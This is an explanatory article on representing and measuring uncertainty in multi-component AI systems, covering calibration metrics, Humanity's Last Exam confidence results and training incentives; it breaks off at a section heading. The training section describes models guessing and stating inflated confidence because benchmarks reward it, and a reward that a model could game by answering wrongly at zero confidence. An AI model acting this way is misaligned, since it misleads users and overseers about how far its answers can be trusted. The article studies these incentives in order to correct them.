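# How Uncertainty Is Represented Across the Parts of an AI System, and How Calibrated Confidence Is Measured

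## What the parts of a system can say about their uncertainty, and what calibration means

Many AI systems consist of components, each with its own input and output, that pass results to one another. A component can be a detector that finds pedestrians in a camera image, a language model that turns a sentence into a search query, a planner, or a calendar program that a model can call. Every component makes mistakes at some rate, but the next one usually receives the result without any indication of how uncertain it is. Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that attaches a measure of uncertainty to such results. The best-known test of that measure is calibration, which compares stated confidence with how often the results are right.

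For example, a small office assistant might have a reader that turns a user's request into a structured task, a planner that breaks the task into steps, and an actor that carries out the steps by calling the calendar program. A user types "move my meeting with Anna to Friday", but the calendar holds two meetings with Anna, a budget review and a job interview. Based on past requests of this kind, there is a 0.6 chance that the user means the budget review and a 0.4 chance that they mean the interview. If the reader passes on only "budget review", the planner has to treat it as certain, and the actor moves the wrong meeting in four out of ten such cases.

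The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) recommends that a model inside a pipeline return an estimate of its uncertainty along with its prediction, so that the parts downstream can stop or hand the case to a person, as well as carry on. Which of these options make sense depends a good deal on the form of the estimate.

### Forms of the message

Sending only the answer takes the least data but loses the most information about uncertainty. An answer that barely outscored an alternative looks the same as one that had no close alternative.

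Reporting one more number, the probability that the answer is right, adds almost no overhead and fits nearly any interface. It can be all the receiver needs for a single well-defined decision. In a medical screening example from Mucsányi and colleagues, calling a sick patient healthy has a loss of 10, calling a healthy patient sick has a loss of 1, and passing the case to a doctor has a loss of 0.5 whether or not the patient is sick. If p is the probability of disease, the expected losses are 10p, 1 − p and 0.5. The choice with the lowest expected loss is "healthy" when p is below 0.05, "diseased" when p is above 0.5, and the doctor in between.

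The number does not identify the alternatives. A confidence of 0.6 in the budget review does not show the planner that the interview accounts for all of the remaining 0.4, so the planner cannot word a sensible question to the user. A component can supply some of this missing information by attaching a number to each attribute of its answer. In the textbook's example, the numbers for a blurred photograph of a person might be 0.99 for hair colour, 0.39 for eye colour and 0.1 for the shape of the ear.

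A full probability distribution keeps the alternatives and their weights. When there are too many possible answers to list, the component can send samples, which are answers drawn at random in proportion to their probability. Samples also preserve which parts of an answer occur together. Suppose the budget review could only move to this Friday and the interview only to next Friday. If the reader reported the meeting (0.6 against 0.4) and the date (0.6 against 0.4) as separate items, a planner that multiplied them would give the best reading a probability of 0.36 instead of 0.6. It would also assign a total of 0.48 to two impossible combinations. Samples of whole readings avoid this error because each one keeps the meeting and its date together.

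Sampled text answers need to be grouped by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey built on 120 papers, that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, so counting distinct strings overstates the uncertainty. Semantic entropy draws about ten answers, uses a second model to group those that imply each other, and measures the spread across the groups. This is harder to do for agents, because whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences in the task.

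Even a full probability distribution doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A coin tossed ten thousand times and a coin never tossed may both get a 0.5 probability of heads. Two richer forms address this. A second-order distribution is a probability distribution over probability distributions, and a credal set is a (convex) set of distributions that all remain plausible. The software package *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) converts ordinary models into ones that produce these and other forms of output.

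A component can also return a set of candidate answers, or an interval for a quantity, built to contain the truth at a chosen rate. The usual method is conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to set the size of the set. For the office assistant, the set would be "budget review or interview", which gives the planner what it needs to ask a question. But the set doesn't show how likely each candidate is. Hofman and colleagues note that a conformal set also doesn't clearly separate noise in the task from the model's lack of knowledge.

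The last form is words, such as "probably the budget review". They pass through any text interface, and a person can read them directly. But "probably" has no fixed value, so a component must guess a number before comparing it with a threshold. Asking a language model for a number removes that guess, but Lin and colleagues cite evidence that the calibration of such self-reports changes with the wording of the prompt.

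### Keeping the meaning on the way

A probability passed from one part of a system to another keeps its meaning only if both parts attach it to the same event. For example, the reader might output 0.9 as the probability that it copied the name and the day correctly from the sentence. If the planner treats 0.9 as the probability of having the right meeting, it starts with an estimate that is 30 percentage points too high, because that probability is 0.6.

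Multiplying confidences can lead to a similar mistake. If the planner's 0.95 assumes that the reading is correct, multiplying it by the reading's 0.6 gives 0.57, the probability that both are right. If the 0.95 already accounts for a possible misreading, multiplying counts that uncertainty twice.

A component that combines estimates can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose two checking components each examine the request, starting from even odds, and each arrives at a probability of 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) for the budget review. If they used separate evidence, and that evidence is independent once the true meaning is fixed, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, or about 0.94. If both relied on the same line in the same email, the second check adds nothing and the right figure is still 0.8. This matters a lot for systems of language models. Lin and colleagues warn that agents may share training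 histories, so their agreement may come from correlated errors. The combining component therefore needs either some record of what each estimate is based on or a model of how the senders' errors are correlated.

*Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) describes how uncertainty can pass along a chain of models. In its driving example, one model detects pedestrians, another places them in a three-dimensional scene, and a third predicts where they will go. A model in the middle of the chain can take the previous model's uncertainty as an input and pass on an updated estimate. If that model is a black box bought from a supplier and can't accept such an input, the engineers can route the uncertainty around it to the next model, perhaps with a safety margin for whatever uncertainty the black box adds. Some models use uncertainty only internally,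 for instance to give confident detections more weight when merging overlapping boxes. Testing is difficult because few real datasets contain inputs with uncertainty attached, and because chains of models differ so much between applications that there is little general research on them.

In theory, the cleanest design is for every component to send a posterior, a probability distribution over the possibilities given its evidence, to a single controller that combines them by the rules of probability. Lin and colleagues discuss this design but found no agent system in their corpus that uses it.

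### Noise, missing knowledge and ambiguity

The right response to uncertainty depends on its cause. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or noise in the task itself. Whether the meeting before Anna's will overrun is partly luck, and more training for the reader or planner would not change that. The sensible response is to leave slack in the plan or accept the risk. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. The planner may have no information on whether Anna is free on Friday, but it can look this up in her calendar. A request or observation is ambiguous when it has several reasonable readings. If a request could refer to more than one meeting, the system should ask the user, who knows which one they meant.

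For a system that has to act, ambiguity should have its own name, because a single question can remove it completely, whereas no one can answer a question about how a die will land. Textbooks often classify ambiguity as aleatoric uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues do so with a photograph of a desk, for which "desk", "screen" and "coffee mug" are all defensible labels. Lin and colleagues also list an underspecified instruction as aleatoric, and give clarification as the remedy.

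For the split between noise and ignorance there is an exact formula, which applies when several models remain plausible after training. Write H for entropy, the standard measure of spread, which is one bit for a fair coin and zero for a sure thing. Then

$$H(\text{average prediction}) = \text{average of } H(\text{each prediction}) + \text{disagreement between the models}.$$

The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, and the second, which information theorists call mutual information, is the epistemic part. Suppose two equally plausible models predict whether Anna will accept the new time. If both give a probability of 0.5, the total uncertainty is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one gives 1 and the other gives 0, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic, so it would help to find out which model is right. If a component sends only the 0.5,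 the recipient can't tell these two cases apart.

The formula is hard to apply to language models. A deployed model is one fixed set of weights, and Lin and colleagues explain that treating it as the only plausible model makes the disagreement term zero, so uncertainty from lack of knowledge is counted as noise. The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is also less firm for agents than for passive predictors. A single reading from an unreliable tool is noisy, but an agent can call the tool again or check a second source, reducing uncertainty that looked irreducible one step earlier.

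### Calibration, ranking and coverage

A component's confidence is calibrated if, for every confidence level p it uses, a share p of the answers it gives at that level are right. Suppose the reader component gave 100 answers at confidence 0.9, of which 70 were right, and 100 at 0.6, of which 60 were right. Its confidence is calibrated at 0.6 but 20 percentage points too high at 0.9.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses this into one figure. The tester sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

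$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert \mathrm{accuracy}_m - \mathrm{confidence}_m \rvert.$$

For the reader this is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0 = 0.10.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the mean of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the calculation doesn't require bins. Among the answers given with 0.9 confidence, the 70 right ones contribute 0.01 each and the 30 wrong ones 0.81 each, an average of 0.25. The answers given with 0.6 confidence average 0.24, so the overall score is 0.245.

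The Brier score, unlike ECE, is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a component gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. If an answer is right with true probability p and the component reports q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p) and is lowest only when q = p. Mucsányi and colleagues illustrate this with a bet on rain, where a forecaster paid under a proper rule can expect to make the most money by reporting the true probability.

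In 1973 Allan Murphy split the score into parts. With answers grouped by their stated confidence,

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{base-rate term}.$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy (despite the name, lower is better). For the reader it is ½ × 0.2² = 0.02. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies lie from the overall accuracy, which is 0.65. Both groups differ from it by 0.05, so resolution is 0.05² = 0.0025. The base-rate term is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275 and depends only on how often the component is right. The sum is 0.02 − 0.0025 + 0.2275 = 0.245, as before. Resolution is tiny because the reader's two confidence levels hardly separate good answers from bad ones.

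AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures that separation directly. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. There are 130 × 70 = 9,100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 2,800 of them and the two tie in 4,500, so AUROC is (2,800 + 2,250) / 9,100, or about 0.555. Assigning confidence at random would give 0.5 on average. AUROC depends only on order, so halving every confidence would leave it unchanged. It can also be high for the wrong reason. Lin and colleagues note that a measure that only tracks output length can look predictive when length happens to correlate with correctness.

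If the reader instead gave every answer a confidence of 0.65, it would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, and its Brier score of 0.2275 would be better than the original. Its AUROC would be 0.5, because identical confidences don't rank the answers. How useful these confidences are depends on how the planner uses them. If the assistant can either act or leave the request alone, and a right action scores 1 while a wrong one scores −2, acting has a positive expected score when the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. With a constant 0.65, the planner never acts and scores 0. With the original, badly calibrated confidences, it acts on the 0.9 answers and scores 70 − 60 = 10.

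If the loss for a wrong action rises to 4, the result reverses. The threshold is now 0.8, so the planner still acts on the answers marked 0.9 and loses 50. Recalibration on past results would correct the 0.9 to 0.7, removing the overconfidence while keeping the ranking.

| Confidences for the same 200 answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Earned if a wrong action loses 2 | Earned if a wrong action loses 4 |
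|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.555 | 10 | −50 |
| 0.65 throughout | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.555 | 10 | 0 |

Neither calibration nor ranking alone makes confidence useful. ECE measures only calibration, so reporting it alone leaves ranking untested.

ECE depends on the number of bins and on whether they have equal width or hold equal numbers of answers. Lin and colleagues cite work showing that these choices can change which method scores best. In wide bins, overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel. Suppose a component gets 80 of 100 answers right at confidence 0.9 and 70 of 100 right at confidence 0.6. With a separate bin for each group, the ECE is 0.10. With one bin for both, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so the ECE is 0. Narrow bins hold fewer answers, so chance has a larger effect. Even for a perfectly calibrated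 component, a bin of ten answers at confidence 0.5 has an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 0.12 by chance, compared with about 0.013 for a bin of a thousand. An ECE of 0.10 on a few dozen tasks is therefore almost no evidence about calibration.

Sets and intervals need a different measure, coverage, which is the share of cases in which the set or interval contains the truth. (In work on models that may decline to answer, the same word means the share of questions answered.) Huge sets easily reach high coverage, so testers also report set size. Coverage is also an average, so it can hide poor results on individual cases. Hofman and colleagues tested conformal sets on images of mouse bones that many people had labelled, with a coverage target of 90%. One standard method reached 90.0% coverage with an average of 1.46 labels per set. But for only 74% of the images, the set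 held at least 90% of the probability implied by the annotators' labels. A rival method raised that figure to 79%, but its sets were larger, with an average of 1.82 labels.

Everything so far concerns one answer at a time. An agent that works through many steps needs calibration for the whole task, and good calibration at each step does not guarantee this.

### What a question is worth

Uncertainty matters to a system mainly because the system can act to reduce it. The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after learning something rather than before. Lin and colleagues trace the idea to Ronald Howard's work in 1966. In the earlier example, the two possible meetings have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the right action is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, acting at once on the likelier reading has an expected value of 0.6. A question that settles which meeting is meant raises this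 to 1. If the interruption reduces that value by 0.1, asking is still worth 0.9, so the assistant should ask.

If the readings are 0.95 and 0.05 instead, the same question gains only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 deducted for asking. The value of asking also depends on how accurate the reply is. If the user replies hastily and the reply is right only 80% of the time, whichever meeting is meant, following it yields 0.8, or 0.7 after the deduction. A reply that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because it would never give the assistant a reason to change its first guess. These calculations assume that the 0.6 is accurate. An overconfident reader that reports 0.95 when the truth is 0.6 makes the planner skip a question worth asking.

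Exploration means trying an option with an uncertain result in order to learn about it. It produces new information, whereas asking someone or looking something up retrieves information that already exists. The benefit comes in later decisions. Suppose the office assistant has an old room-booking service that works 60% of the time and a new one that is equally likely to always work or never work. If only one booking remains, the old service is the better choice, with a 0.6 chance of success against 0.5. If ten remain, trying the new service once and then using the better of the two yields an average of 0.5 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.7 successes, against 6 for staying with the old one. Mucsányi and colleagues describe a real case in the search for fast ways to charge batteries. The software predicted each battery's lifetime from its first 100 charging cycles and then recommended the next charging protocols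 to test, balancing those with a high predicted lifetime against those whose lifetime was still very uncertain.

### How the methods compare

Hofman and colleagues tested whether richer forms of message carry better information. Under common protocols, they compared 23 methods, including single networks, second-order distributions, credal sets and recalibrated models.

One task was selective prediction, in which a model may decline the cases it is least sure of. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a single ordinary network scored 0.927 (its accuracy on the photographs it kept, averaged over all rates of declining). The best method, a deep ensemble, averages the predictions of several separately trained copies of the network and scored 0.935. The best credal method scored 0.934. On this task, even the best methods improved only slightly on a single network that predicts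 one distribution.

The gap widened when the task was to detect photographs unlike any in the training data, the standard proxy for measuring epistemic uncertainty. The single network's AUROC was 0.779 on photographs clearly unlike the training data, compared with 0.820 for the deep ensemble and 0.828 for the best credal method. Two methods that train one network to output a second-order distribution directly did worse than the single network on both tasks, and one of them scored 0.564, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. An output format that can represent epistemic uncertainty therefore does not guarantee a useful estimate of it.

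On the mouse-bone images, where the annotators' labels give a fair idea of the true distribution, three kinds of credal set contained that distribution in only 2% to 4% of cases.

The most surprising results came from active learning, where the model picks which examples people should label next. In theory, epistemic uncertainty should suit this task well, since it marks what more data could teach. On one of the tabular datasets, labelling examples at random gave an average accuracy of 0.875, and labelling those where an ordinary network's top two classes were closest gave 0.890. A deep ensemble reached 0.783 when it picked by epistemic uncertainty and 0.857 when it picked by total uncertainty. None of the second-order or credal methods matched random selection on that dataset. On a set of small photographs, the deep ensemble scored 0.843 against the ordinary network's 0.815, but mostly because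 it was already a stronger classifier. Hofman and colleagues suspect that noise is high near the boundaries between classes, where labels are also informative. They allow that the problem may be current estimates of epistemic uncertainty rather than the principle of using it.

They conclude that no single ranking of methods holds across tasks, and that deep ensembles are the safest choice for getting decent results on all of them. The tests covered single classifiers, mostly on images, not chains of components. An ensemble also requires several trained copies of a model, but a language model is normally deployed as a single copy. Its developers mostly have to rely on the probabilities it assigns to its own words, on repeated samples, or on a numerical confidence estimate that the model writes when prompted.

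## One language model's stated confidence on very hard questions: Humanity's Last Exam

If a language model reports 95% confidence in a wrong answer, no later planner can recover the doubt that the model left out. So it makes sense to examine one model answering questions on its own before examining chains of components. Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in January 2025, is a convenient test because it records a confidence with every answer and its questions are hard enough that even strong models get many wrong.

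### How the exam works

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest have a short exact answer. Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models of the time. A short-answer question went to human reviewers only if every model failed, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. About 13,000 questions met these conditions.

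Under the standard prompt, a model writes an explanation, an answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. Another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, then compares the answer with the official one and extracts the confidence score. If the response contains no score, o3-mini is instructed to enter 100, so a model that writes only "I don't know" is recorded as giving a wrong answer with 100% confidence.

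To turn these records into one figure, Phan and colleagues use code from *PixMix* (2021), a paper on making image classifiers more reliable. The result is a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. Like ECE, it compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin of answers. But it squares the gaps before averaging them and takes the square root at the end:

$$\mathrm{RMS\ error} = \sqrt{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,(\mathrm{accuracy}_m - \mathrm{confidence}_m)^2}.$$

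Squaring gives large gaps more weight. The office assistant's reader was 20 percentage points overconfident on half its answers and exact on the other half, so its ECE was 0.10 but its RMS error was √(½ × 0.2²), or about 0.14. With the same bins, RMS error is never smaller than ECE, so figures from this exam can look worse than ECE figures from elsewhere. An RMS error of 80 points could correspond to an ECE anywhere from 64 to 80 points.

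### Accuracy rose faster than calibration improved

The models of early 2025 answered nearly every question wrong, almost always with high confidence. GPT-4o got 2.7% of the questions right with a calibration error of 89 points, so its average recorded confidence must have been at least about 75%.

By 2026 both figures had changed a lot. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard gives accuracy and calibration error for more than fifty models, and Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* lists some of Scale's figures as of May 2026. In the table below, the first eight rows are the early results from Phan and colleagues, and the last five are from the May list. For comparison, the final column shows the calibration error of a model with the same accuracy that stated 95% confidence every time.

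| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Error if it always stated 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 | 92 |
| Grok 2 | 3.0 | 87 | 92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1 | 84 | 91 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6 | 88 | 90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6 | 82 | 88 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 83 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 8.5 | 73 | 87 |
| o3-mini, high effort (text questions only) | 13.4 | 80 | 82 |
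| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 24.4 | 67 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 36.2 | 47 | 59 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 40.6 | 50 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 44.3 | 38 | 51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 46.4 | 51 | 49 |

The measure matters because an overconfident model can reduce its calibration error without getting any better at telling which of its answers are likely to be wrong. If a model always states 95% confidence, its calibration error is 95 percentage points minus its accuracy. Each point of accuracy it gains therefore lowers the error by a point, and at 95% accuracy it would appear perfectly calibrated.

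Google's models fit this pattern closely. From Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the error fell by 37 points while accuracy rose by 42. The newer model's error is slightly above the yardstick, so there is no sign that it expresses doubt better than the older one. The errors of GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 are 12 or 13 points below the yardstick, so these models do report lower confidence than a model that is always sure, but they are still far from calibrated.

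Calibration can improve much further than that without any gain in accuracy. One model on Scale's board has 46.5% accuracy, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but a calibration error of only 20, so its average confidence cannot have been above about 67%. The board's most accurate model, at 54.8%, has an error of 39, almost exactly what it would get by stating 95% confidence on every question.

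For some of the newest models, only accuracy is available. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* results put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%. Scale's board lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 46.1% but does not report its calibration error. The board ranks models by accuracy, although Scale Labs stresses that calibration is also important.

### Problems with the measurement

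The filter that made the exam hard also made some models look more overconfident than they are. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on ordinary questions, gives 90% confidence to 1,000 of them, and gets 900 right. If an exam keeps only the 100 it missed, it scores 0% at 90% confidence. The filtering used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, so this applies to them directly. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low accuracy is partly by design. But I don't think the filter explains most of the overconfidence, since Grok 2 wasn't used in the filtering and still had an error of 87.

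Wrong answer keys also distort the results. Reviewers did not have to check a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in July 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. Phan and colleagues ran their own audits, with several experts per question and a chance for the question's author to reply, and found expert disagreement of 15.4% for the public set and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. Counting every question with a single dissenting expert would raise the second figure to 25%. The error rate may be higher in physics. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) audited 202 text-only physics questions from the exam and attributed 86 of the 98 final rejections to errors in the benchmark, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model.

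If the answer key is wrong, a confident correct answer is scored as a confident mistake. If 15.4% of the keys were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly with 100% confidence would show a calibration error of about 15 points. That is small compared with GPT-4o's error of 89 but large compared with an error of 20. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected edition of the exam, also found that flawed questions bias both reported accuracy and reported calibration. The organisers now maintain HLE-Rolling, a version they update with corrections and harder questions.

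Phan and colleagues treat high calibration error as a sign of hallucination, the confident production of falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects with two extreme cases. A model that always answers wrongly and states 0% confidence hallucinates every time but has a calibration error of 0. A model that always answers correctly and states 0% confidence never hallucinates but has a calibration error of 100%. The objection is sound as a point of definition, but the first model is harmless to a planner that receives its answers, because its stated confidence correctly marks every answer as wrong.

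A low calibration error also doesn't show that a model states higher confidence on its correct answers than on its wrong ones, since the office assistant was perfectly calibrated while stating 0.65 for every answer. Scale's leaderboard reports no measure of this ranking, such as AUROC.

### Three ways to get a confidence out of a language model

The exam asks the model to state its confidence as a number, which is only one way to measure confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with token probabilities and agreement among samples, and finds that each has a different weakness.

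A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each one. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, so an answer with two tokens of probability 0.9 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.72. This requires no extra computation from the model, which produces the token probabilities anyway. But the developer needs access to them, and Oh and colleagues note that most leading models don't consistently provide it. The product also covers only one exact wording, so it understates the model's confidence in a meaning that it could phrase in several ways. Long answers make this worse, because every additional token lowers the product.

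Sampling avoids the need for access. The developer asks the same question several times and checks how often the answers agree. The semantic entropy described earlier, which Lin and colleagues trace to papers by Kuhn and colleagues in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues in 2024, is a version of this. Suppose ten answers to a question about Australia's capital come out as follows:

- "Canberra" four times
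- "It's Canberra" three times
- "The capital is Canberra" once
- "Sydney" twice

Treating these as four different strings gives shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and an entropy of 1.85 bits. Grouping them by meaning gives shares of 0.8 for Canberra and 0.2 for Sydney and lowers the entropy to 0.72 bits, so most of the apparent uncertainty was about phrasing. The largest group's share, 0.8, can also serve as a confidence, although it may not be calibrated.

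Measuring semantic entropy takes a lot of compute. Ten samples for each question on Humanity's Last Exam would mean generating 25,000 answers, many of them with long reasoning, and then comparing their meanings. Agreement among the samples can also be misleading, because a model that has thoroughly learned a mistake will repeat it in all ten, and its semantic entropy will be zero.

Stated confidence works through any text interface and adds only a few tokens. Oh and colleagues say its weakness is that it lacks a theoretical basis. The model generates the number as text, like the rest of its answer, and nothing ties that number to how often the model is right unless training happens to do so. They still consider a better-founded version promising, because the other two methods are often unavailable or too resource-intensive.

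### What training does to confidence

Language models start out fairly well calibrated in one narrow sense. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word of a body of text, and the best way to do that is to give each possible continuation its true probability. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of calibration makes some false statements unavoidable, even if the training text contains no errors.

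Their proof turns the language model into a classifier. Take a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones, and label a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. If V is the number of valid statements, then

$$\text{error rate when writing} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{error rate when classifying} - \frac{V}{E} - \delta,$$

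where δ measures a form of miscalibration and is small for a well-pretrained model. Suppose a model has no information about some people's birthdays and spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates. No statement reaches the threshold, so the classifier labels everything false and is wrong half the time. There are 364 false dates for each true one, so the bound on the writing error is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. This is almost exactly how often a random date would be wrong. In a related result, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

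A model can escape the bound by raising δ, for instance by writing "I don't know" far more often than its training text would predict. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that a good assistant's next-word probabilities should be poorly calibrated. The confidence it states about its answers can still be perfectly calibrated.

Later training changes these probabilities. Developers usually tune a pretrained model on human preferences, rewarding the kinds of response that people rate highly. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report showed that the pretrained model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but matched it much less well after this tuning. A plausible reason is that people's ratings don't depend on whether the model's probabilities are accurate. This evidence covers only the token probabilities of one older model, so it doesn't show how tuning affects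 the confidence numbers that current models write.

Grading also encourages models to guess. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets over three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy is slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which declines more often and makes far fewer errors. They also had four leading models answer each question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four, but it also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it.

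They propose stating the scoring rule in the question. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and declining scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, that threshold is 75%. Testers can then vary the penalty and see whether the model declines more often as the penalty rises. When the instructions specified how answers would be scored, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini on accuracy, because it guessed when wrong answers carried no penalty.

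This argument explains guessing better than it explains the results on Humanity's Last Exam. A model can guess on every question there and state 5% confidence without lowering its accuracy. Accuracy-based grading doesn't reward the model for stating 95% instead; it leaves the stated confidence untrained. Penalties for errors won't help much either if the model's estimate is badly off, since a model that estimates a 95% chance of being right will still answer when the threshold is 75%.

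A more direct approach is to reward the number itself. Damani and colleagues proposed this in 2025 in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, under the name reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model reasons, answers and states a confidence q, and training rewards it with

$$\text{reward} = y - (q - y)^2,$$

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has a true probability p of being right, the expected reward works out to p² − (q − p)². The model does best by stating q = p, and by choosing the answer with the highest p.

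Suppose an answer has a 10% chance of being right. Ordinary training on correctness gives it an expected reward of 0.1 whatever confidence the model states. Under RLCR, the expected reward is 0.01 if the model states 10% and −0.71 if it states 95%.

The choice of penalty matters, especially on hard questions. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect result by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Adding the reward for correctness removes that incentive, but it would not do so with a logarithmic penalty, another common proper scoring rule. An answer with a 20% chance of being right, given with 20% confidence, would then earn about −0.30 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

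Damani and colleagues report that RLCR improved calibration without reducing accuracy, both on tasks like those in training and on others, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. In a system with several components, RLCR has an advantage over training a model to decline, because the component that receives the answer also gets a probability and can apply its own threshold. However, RLCR needs training questions with reliable answers, since wrong answer keys would teach the model to state the wrong confidence. A good score on the training tasks also doesn't guarantee calibration on unfamiliar ones, where a warning would be most useful to a planner.

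## Two-stage prediction: passing on one answer, samples or an interval

Even a well-calibrated confidence helps a system only if the next component receives it in a usable form. The smallest system where this matters has two stages, an upstream predictor that produces an intermediate result and a downstream predictor that takes that result as input.

### One answer or the whole distribution

Suppose a user asks a travel assistant for a seat on the morning flight "on 3/5". Date order varies by country, so the reader component gives a probability of 0.6 to 3 May and 0.4 to 5 March. A second component estimates that the chance of the flight still having a free seat is 0.2 on 3 May and 0.9 on 5 March.

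If the reader passes on only its best reading, the system estimates the chance of a free seat at 0.2. If it passes on both readings with their weights, the estimate is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48. Provided the numbers from both components are right, 0.48 is the correct probability of a free seat on the day the user meant, and 0.2 is far too low only because the reader left out the second reading.

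The full distribution also changes what the assistant should do. Trying to book 3 May has a 0.12 chance of getting the user a seat on the right day, while trying to book 5 March has a 0.36 chance, even though 5 March is the less likely reading. But trying 5 March also has a 0.54 chance of getting a seat on the wrong day. A planner that receives only "3 May" can't make this comparison.

Keeping the alternatives also lets later evidence correct an earlier component. If the user mentions that the flight still had free seats this morning, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of 3 May to 0.12 / 0.48 = 0.25 and raises that of 5 March to 0.75. This correction is impossible if the reader has discarded 5 March.

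Sometimes a single number is enough. If a taxi costs €2 per kilometre and the expected distance is 10 kilometres, the expected fare is €20 however uncertain the distance is, because the fare is a linear function of distance. If there were a surcharge for trips over 12 kilometres, the expected distance would not be enough, because it doesn't show how likely a longer trip is. Averaging the two dates makes no sense, since it gives a date in early April, which the user didn't mean.

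### Passing on samples

A long sentence can have an enormous number of possible grammatical analyses, which makes it hard to sum over them all. *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors* (Finkel, Manning and Ng, 2006) addresses this problem in chains of text-analysis components. At the time, such chains usually passed on only the best output of each stage, so an early parsing mistake carried into every later stage.

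Finkel and colleagues treated the chain as a Bayesian network, a model in which each stage's output is a random variable that depends on earlier ones. They drew one analysis at random from the first component, according to its probabilities, and fed it to the next component, which drew its own output in the same way. After many passes, they took the most common final answer. They reported gains on both semantic role labelling (identifying who did what to whom in a sentence) and textual entailment (deciding whether one passage implies another).

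The drawback of passing on samples is that the downstream components must run once for each sample. In the flight example, estimating the 0.48 from 10 sampled dates gives a standard error of about 0.11, and using 100 samples reduces this to about 0.03. A hundred runs take little compute for a small parser but may take a lot for a large language model.

Sampling also can't correct errors in the distribution the samples come from. If the reader overconfidently gave 0.95 to 3 May, even a million samples would put the chance of a free seat near 0.235. Conformal prediction avoids this problem by relying on a model's errors on past examples instead of its reported probabilities.

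### How conformal prediction builds an interval

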